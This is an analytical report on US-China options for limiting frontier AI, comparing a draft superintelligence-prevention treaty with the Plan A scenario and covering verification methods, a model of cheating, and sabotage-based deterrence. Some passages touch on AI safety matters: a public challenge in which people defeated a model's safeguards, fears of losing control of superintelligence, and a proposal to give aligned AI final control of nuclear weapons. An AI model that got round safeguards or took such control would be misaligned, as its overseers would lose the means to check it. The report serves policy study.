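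Recent events mostly favour McGuire's view. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but an American rule tightening China's access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump's talk of joint guardrails is some evidence against McGuire's view, since he had been reluctant to add any in September, but he also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". According to the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That aim is compatible with an incident channel but not with an equal cap on AI.

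The best argument for the channel as a first step is that the reporting rules and technical staff it requires would also help a government enforce a limit on its own companies. This argument doesn't depend on trust, because either government could put them in place before its rival had agreed to a limit.

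## What would a treaty to limit frontier AI contain?

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on frontier AI, but researchers outside government have worked out in some detail what one might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of fifteen articles that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers who drafted it work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction.

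*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI race ends in disaster. Its new proposal, Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that co-author Thomas Larsen wants the final stretch of development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

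| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Computing power used in training | Capability, with a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| AI research | Bans work that makes general AI stronger or cheaper | Makes all of it public |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Mostly bargaining between the two |
| What other countries get | The right to own AI chips and run existing models | New models, data centres and a share of the wealth |
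| Response to violations | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of both sides' data centres, if the deal collapses |
| When it ends | No date | Around 2040 |

### The draft agreement

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used 66 times the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs need no approval. The draft allows people to keep using existing models but limits further training of them to 10²³ operations per run. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

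Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level, so cheating with a cluster just under the limit would be slow. On the same assumptions, the 750 chips that trigger the American export rule of November 2026 would reach the banned level in about 16 days, and a data centre with 100,000 would reach it in less than three hours. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find and declare all the clusters, which looks optimistic, while an appendix allows up to two years for those with fewer than 100 chips.

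A limit on computing power would not work for long by itself, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. The 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection.

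The draft therefore also bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Teaching or publishing prohibited work would also be a violation, though research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. There is some precedent for this. Since 1946, American law has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it. But developing a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that such a project would be hard to detect.

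An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could act only when both agreed, even to order a short-notice inspection or to find a member in violation. As written, the agreement would therefore let either country block an inspection of its own territory, a power close to the veto that Baruch tried to abolish in 1946.

The draft gets around the veto by letting members act alone. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, preferably after trying sanctions. The Council would review the action only afterwards, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Baruch's critics had argued that great powers would act without the Council's permission anyway, and the draft formally allows this.

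A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The United States would have to give up much of its AI industry to leave on these terms, so the right to withdraw would be of little use to a government that obeyed the rules.

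### Plan A

Under the Plan A scenario, the US and Chinese governments declare their computing facilities, halt all new training and negotiate. Training then resumes in monitored data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the limit, at roughly the level of top human experts, and use the resulting systems to work on alignment. The fullest short account of the terms is *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario.

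He gives three reasons for not simply stopping. Deals between rivals tend to collapse, and the race could then resume in worse conditions. The two countries would also fail to find some chips, about 1.5% of the existing stock by the AI Futures Project's estimate, and a secret project using them might gain a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, training would keep getting cheaper until anyone with a few hidden supercomputers could build something dangerous.

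The draft agreement tries to slow the fall in training costs by suppressing research. Plan A requires developers to publish their methods, so that rivals and outside experts can spot dangerous work and ask for it to be banned. Each approach worsens the problem the other is meant to solve, because secrecy hides dangerous research from people who might object, and publication gives every secret project the latest methods. A reader commented on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI 2040* that nobody can undo total transparency after trying it.

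Plan A does not extend this openness to the models' weights, because a secret project with a copy of an expert-level model could skip most of the work of reaching superintelligence. According to the scenario's supporting documents, only two months would separate expert-level AI from superintelligence without a deal (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). This short gap is also a weakness of the ceiling itself, since a country that broke the deal openly in 2036, using all its declared data centres, might leave its rival only a few months to respond. The draft agreement sets its limit much further from the danger, so its members would probably have longer to react.

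Plan A contains few rules for settling disagreements. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators approve of it and American ones want a ban, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining, and that neither country would let its rival cripple its economy without knowing how they would resolve disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a deal without such rules would improve on the present, and invited better ideas. Such a deal may be an improvement, but the reply doesn't answer the objection that governments would refuse to sign it.

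Governments might also find Plan A's ending harder to accept than the slowdown. Around 2040, once experts are confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can start a war or stage a coup. Elected leaders and the Chinese leadership still make everyday policy. But handing over nuclear weapons would contradict the 2024 statement by the US and China that humans should keep control of them.

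### How would a pause end?

Finke reviewed how earlier arms and environmental treaties end and found that none of them specifies what would count as success. They set a time limit, allow countries to withdraw, or both. He then graded several ways of ending a limit on AI:

| The limit ends when | Tracks the real danger | Easy to confirm | Precedent | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
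| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | High | Companies prepare to race on the day |
| Safety research has progressed enough | High | Medium | Low | Companies aim for the test, not for safety |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Low | Someone stages an incident to keep the limit |
| A joint global project exists | Medium | High | Low | A country whose membership is essential holds out |

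The grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. A limit on frontier AI keeps the most dangerous systems from being built, so a few years without incidents under the limit would be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Safety evidence is the only condition that addresses the danger directly, but there is no agreement on what the evidence should be. In one test that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours looking for an input that would defeat a model's safeguards in all ten test cases, and none succeeded. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A panel of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but governments might disagree with the panel about which risks mattered, and would be reluctant to let it make the decision for them.

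A joint project would let its members balance speed against safety without fear of a competitor. But someone would still have to decide when the project could build more capable AI, and the project could become more powerful than the countries that created it.

Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The members would then have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end, so a country that wanted to resume racing would only have to refuse an extension. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would instead keep its ban in place by default. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and expert consensus that the methods work, but those conditions are not in the treaty text. Any amendment needs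 the consent of both powers, so either could keep the ban in force forever. The default could matter more than the conditions, because the two governments may well disagree about the evidence.

They differ on withdrawal for a similar reason. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice, because an outsider could build a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to respond. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice so that the remaining members can watch the departing country give up its chips.

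### What would the world give up?

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices, and that people could keep the benefits of existing models. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

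The promise about existing models is now outdated, however. It was based on the assumption, in August 2025, that running them would do little to help anyone build superintelligence. According to the draft's commentary, once AI can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to restrict how people use models as well as how they train them. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei warned of in September 2026 is this kind of work. A treaty signed today would therefore probably need stricter rules than the draft's, and its signatories would have to give up more.

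According to Plan A, almost nothing would be lost. Rodriguez and Cox summarise a forecast in which the economy still roughly doubles every year, and Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035. A "citizen's dividend" would pay each American $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend would therefore grow 64-fold in two years while an economy that doubled each year would grow fourfold, so it would have to take a much larger share of output. Mowshowitz considers the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan could work even with much slower growth (*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). He also concedes that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since it would require large sacrifices to prevent something they don't think is about to happen.

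### Would a treaty entrench the powerful?

A limit on new models could protect the lead of the companies that already have the best ones, and a council of two countries could protect the lead of those countries. The draft is more open to the second criticism than the first, because other states could join its Council only if both founders agreed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gave special status to five nuclear powers. Plan A would let dozens of companies in several countries catch up, but its other members would have very little voting power.

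Both plans also give governments new means of control. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that serve customers would remain private under Plan A. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan guarantees full privacy for only 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, one millionth of the 100 billion it allows without that guarantee. Most businesses and political campaigns would run on AI in that world. The plan's author replied that it would still work with a much larger private share. Scher and colleagues argue that an unrestricted race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument for some public control, but it doesn't justify postponing the protections against abuse.

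### What about countries outside the deal?

Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, a deal between the US and China would hold only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. Their proposal restrains outsiders mainly through the chip supply. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, although outsiders could still rent monitored chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

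This would probably work against most countries for some years, since building an independent chip industry is slow. It would work less well as training became cheaper. The draft's last resort is force, and its precedents are the sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 air strikes on Iraq. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The draft gives no precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia, which might regard an attack on its data centres as the start of a war, whatever the members had agreed. Bringing the other nuclear powers into the agreement early, with real benefits, would be much safer than relying on force.

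### Who would sign?

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for a treaty does not exist. The Plan A group puts its plan's chances at 3% to 15%, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), and thinks an unrestrained race is the most likely outcome. It expects the leading AI companies to oppose the plan because they would lose their lead.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the dispute over which country ends up ahead is a deeper problem than a lack of concern, and that better inspections would not settle it. Plan A attracts China by giving it American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing, however, would object to a deal that preserved the American lead.

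*Plan A* expects China to agree because it is losing the AI race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that a rising power with a lead in batteries, robots and electricity would accept such an invasive deal over a gap of about eight months in AI. Plan A's author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But a small gap could also leave neither side desperate for one. Fear of falling behind is therefore a weak basis for an agreement. The two governments would probably have to share a fear of losing control of the technology, which corresponds to a high value of C in the models of AI races.

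That kind of fear could also produce something stricter than Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects Plan A to fail as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the attempt might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development. Plan A expresses sympathy for a shutdown, and says the choice depends on how long a deal would last and whether more capable AI would help with safety. Nobody has good evidence on either question.

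### Building up in stages

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty through smaller agreements:

1. The two leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each country starts tracking its chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
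3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. Countries build it under joint safeguards.

The AI incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not yet made the cyberattack promise in the first.

The early stages cost little and are useful even if the later ones never happen. Inspectors need training and equipment, and governments need to know where their own chips are before they can declare them. A crisis might suddenly create political will, and leaders could then act faster if they had already tested the methods.

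The drawback is that AI keeps improving in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Finke would therefore reverse the usual order, imposing a binding limit first and spending the following years deciding what should replace it. The ozone agreements began in 1985 with a promise to do research and added binding limits later, which was workable because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. Starting with a limit would leave less time to prepare inspections, so the two governments would need one simple enough to check with methods they already had.

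## Could each country tell whether the other was cheating?

If both allowed inspections, the United States and China could already count the chips in each other's large data centres. But neither could yet prove what its own chips were computing without exposing secrets, or reliably find a research project in the other country that used only a handful of chips. A limit on large training runs is therefore much easier to check than a limit on research.

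Most proposals focus on compute because it is hard to hide. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power needed for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, and the machines often fill large data centres. Electricity is a poorer starting point because many other things use it, and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up almost no space.

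### Four questions for an inspector

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a scheme for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Companies would first declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Did it follow the rules?
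3. Did the declared clusters do any other large jobs?
4. Are there large clusters that nobody declared?

A country that wants to cheat can choose the violation that is least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of undeclared clusters, it would build an undeclared cluster, and the chance of catching it would be 20%. Checking for the same violation with several independent methods raises the chance of detection. Three methods that each catch 40% of violations would together catch about 78%, because all three would miss only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

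Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The layers are the last six rows of the table, and the first three rows are simpler methods that support them.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival might learn | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips from the factory | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips | Yes, with access |
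| Satellite images | Large sites and their power supplies | Little beyond what is visible anyway | Yes |
| Site visits and cameras | The number of chips, and any that leave | The layout and weak points of a site | Yes, with access |
| Security features in chips | What the chips ran | Models and code, if the security fails | Partly, but not securely enough |
| Network taps | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Data moving between chips, if the tap leaks | Needs research |
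| Power sensors and reruns of declared work | False declarations and unexplained computing | Models, data and code, if the rerun leaks | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know about | Other secrets a source reveals | Yes |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Anything staff let slip | Yes |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Many unrelated secrets | Yes |

### Finding the chips

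Only a handful of companies make cutting-edge chips, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Inspectors could trace a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction.

Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If a country had moved 1.5% of its registered chips elsewhere, an inspector who picked 200 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Owners would have to keep their broken chips, because a discarded chip would look like one that had been moved. The method's main weakness is that it cannot find unregistered chips, such as those that changed hands before the register existed or came from an undeclared factory.

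Plan A depends on this kind of tracking. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would need strong security against cyberattacks. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) sets a target of tracking 98.5% of chips at audited "whitesites".

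Some critics say only a world dictatorship could enforce such rules. The essay replies that governments have regulated foods such as eggs and milk in much the same way for decades. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about ordinary people's freedom, since the rules apply to factories and data centres. But food inspectors rarely deal with a government that is helping producers hide violations, as a country cheating on an AI agreement might.

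How much the missing chips matter depends on where the treaty sets its limit. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a covert project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, out of some 200 million worldwide in early 2029. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in about four days. The covert project would be far behind the declared projects, which have hundreds of times as much compute. But if a treaty had frozen AI at GPT-5's level, it could quickly exceed the limit.

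Governments can use satellites to look for large data centres without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because finding a data centre reveals little about how its owner uses it. Governments could at least agree not to obstruct this monitoring. Scher points out that arms treaties from SALT I to New START contained such a promise.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that on-site inspections could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Giving a rival a list of data centres could help it choose targets for an attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

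### Checking what the chips compute

A camera cannot show whether chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Inspectors could find out by repeating some of the work. The operator would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of the training at random, rerun them on a trusted computer and compare the results with the saved copies.

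A match supports the declaration, but the chips might also have done undeclared work. Power meters and other sensors could help estimate how much computing the cluster did in total. If the declared work accounted for only two-thirds of it, the operator would have to explain the rest.

In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, an error of 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about a month. An operator might also fake results without doing the computation. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better estimates of expected power use and better tests for faked work.

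Rerunning the work requires access to a company's most valuable secrets, including its model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest using a trusted computer cluster that both countries help to protect. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers, while the inspected country would guard the building and restrict what information left it, perhaps to a pass or fail. The cluster would serve the same purpose as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for data centres, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

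Network taps would record a random sample of the data moving between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. The inspected country would worry that the taps were also built for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend that both countries use the same simple, published design, scan every device and take some apart.

The clearest evidence would come from the chips, which could sign a record of whatever they ran. Nvidia and Huawei, among others, have released or announced some of the security features this would need, and the UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these features have a poor security record. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000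 each. Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies.

External devices avoid some of these difficulties. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, proposes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres. *Article VII* of a draft treaty lists inspectors, cameras, sensors, reruns and on-chip mechanisms, and lets the treaty's technical staff choose and update the methods.

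### Relying on people

Anyone working on a secret project might report it, but small projects are hard to catch this way because fewer people could report them. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 92% with 500 people, but only 22% with 50. The real chances could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely.

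Governments could reward people for reporting cheating. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. Such schemes need no new technology, but they would probably reveal more about American projects than Chinese ones, because the Chinese state has more power over potential whistleblowers.

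Interviews also have a precedent, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect other secrets, but few researchers would expose a government project with a government official in the room.

AI may weaken all of these methods. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need fewer people, so fewer could expose it.

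### Why research is harder to check

Scher cites a study that found developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft agreement he helped write would require owners to declare only clusters larger than 16 H100s, so nobody would have to declare the hardware for such research.

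Inspectors also benefit from AI researchers' need for compute, since ideas that look promising in small experiments often fail in larger ones. Inspectors could review the code of training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Hidden research could continue, but its results would be hard to use on the largest machines. A secret data centre could get around this check, and Scher considers such centres the most difficult challenge.

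The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI. He guesses that making the work illegal would reduce it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

He lists 28 measures for checking limits on research. One of the most useful for declared companies is software that reads their code and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to make sure that the software saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Full-time auditors could also work inside the companies, as federal regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. But inspectors who review research, unlike those who count chips, may see the ideas that give a company its lead.

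Plan A would publish the research instead. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that somebody might then publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another said that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no source. That figure may be consistent with the study Scher cites, because an idea that takes little compute to develop can still be useful only in large training runs.

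The first reader wanted both countries to keep research secret and place officials in each other's laboratories. A third reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other noticing. If such an algorithm exists, neither country could verify that the other was obeying a limit on its use, whether the research was published or kept secret between them.

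### How much certainty is enough?

No set of methods would catch every violation, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the dispute over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

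He warns that better tools could make the bargaining harder. Software that finds more cheating in a country's records can also extract more secrets from them, so the inspected country may hand over less. As a test case, he describes an agreement in which each country announces large training runs in advance but can still carry them out. This would reduce surprises, and both countries might want it if neither expected a small lead to last, but a country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to give warning.

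Governments would also need a way to handle suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks, and finally pausing a cluster or imposing partial penalties. Each step takes time, so the process is useful only if it ends before the suspected cheat gets too far ahead.

### How long would the other side have?

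Gan tries to calculate that time. In his main example, two countries pause AI development when the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up. Most of its progress (81% at first) comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

The follower needs less time to catch up as the pause goes on. In the model, compute doubles every six months even though neither country is supposed to use it to improve AI. A secret project that starts in the second year therefore has more chips than one that starts on the first day, but needs to make the same amount of progress.

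Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. He assigns these values to each country's possible outcomes:

- Successful cheating is worth 3.2.
- Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, before monitoring costs.
- An open race is worth 1.0.
- Waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

A country that catches its rival in time will restart its own programme, because restarting gives it 1.0 rather than 0.6. The rival then gets 1.0 as well. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average. This equals the 2.5 from complying when p is about 32%, so inspectors need at least that chance of catching a secret advance within the response window.

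A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. If inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the window is w months, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32% needed for deterrence, m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while mutual restraint raises it by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than restraint raises it.

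| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of restraint after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is the last date at which both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. Other assumptions change the date:

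| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

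Safety research helps because it makes restraint less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, the value of restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is where the model stops applying, because the example assumes a three-year pause, and after that point the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

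Plan A's five-year pause would run past all of these dates. Growing compute shortens the period in which verification is workable, so limiting the production of new chips should extend it. Baker and colleagues mention such limits as a costly way to keep verification workable, but Plan A lets compute keep growing.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the dates are not forecasts. The more useful result is that a pause can become harder to police while the visible gap between the countries stays the same.

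The model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but not what a rival could learn from it, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A rough way to include this damage to security is to raise the cost of monitoring. In the main example, the agreement fails from the first day if that cost rises from 27 to more than 47, so security damage worth about three-quarters of the original cost would be enough to prevent a deal.

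Governments might also want more certainty than the model requires. A secret advance with a 32% chance of being caught still succeeds 68% of the time. Catching 90% of secret advances would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for, even at the start of the pause.

The follower in the example depends heavily on copying, and its own research produces only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. China may be much stronger than that, since Qwen3-Max used about a quarter of the compute estimated for GPT-5. For a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute and no copying, Gan's formula gives an initial window of about eight months, and the agreement would last only about three months.

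Other assumptions make the agreement look more fragile than it may be. In the model, the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. But in the main example, a leader that waited out the full three years would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts, at month 39.6. The deadline matters less if a temporary lead brings no lasting advantage.

The agreement can also fail if both governments think a race is very dangerous. In one of Gan's simulations, both put the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80%, and the leader would prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less dangerous, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

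### What could start now

Declarations, site visits, cameras, interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers mainly need the two governments' consent. They have not given it, and getting it may be harder than developing a new sensor. Secure chips, network taps, reliable power estimates and tests for faked work need both consent and more research. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that the plan's verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

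Some of that work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testing programme in which independent attackers control the test plan and publish the failures they find. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for further research and testing with public authorities and companies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

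Either country could fund this research without a treaty. But each will find it hard to accept equipment that only the other has designed and tested, so their experts would need to start working together well before inspectors could use it.

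## Could the threat of sabotage restrain both sides without a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a form of restraint that, unlike inspections, could begin without both governments' consent. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to gain dominance. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They called the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

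MAIM is partly a prediction that states will behave this way and partly advice on how to make the standoff safer. It starts from the belief that sole control of superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. A government that only expects its rival to lose control of the system has a similar motive for sabotage, since the loss of control would threaten its own country too. Tan's "suicide region" assumes that the rival will deploy a dangerous system whatever anyone else does, and sabotage would undercut that assumption.

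The threat of sabotage restrains a country only if its rivals can detect its AI project in time, can disable it, would be willing to do so, and can keep the resulting conflict limited.

### A threat to strike first

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Each side can see missiles coming, knows who fired them, and expects enough of its own weapons to survive to devastate the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

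| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards dominance through AI |
| How the other side knows | It detects the missiles | It relies mainly on spying |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables an AI project |
| What must survive a first strike | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing, because the saboteur moves first |
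| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. He points out that peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics hold MAIM to the wrong standard. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, which don't depend on retaliation. They also argue that the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

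That deals with the missing second strike. But a country under MAD can avoid an attack by not launching one, while under MAIM it could be attacked for research inside its own borders, perhaps because its rival misread what the research was for.

### Can rivals see the project?

Spies and satellites can track chips and data centres, but these don't reliably show how close a country is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. DeepSeek had used better algorithms to build it with much less computing power than American companies were using.

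False alarms and missed warnings are both dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack. If Washington missed a new Chinese algorithm, it might not attack until it was too late. Arnold worries that each side, knowing the other faces the same uncertainty, would feel pressure to move first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. They're right that governments would spy on each other anyway. But announcing that spying could lead to sabotage gives the other side more reason to hide its work, which would make mistakes more likely.

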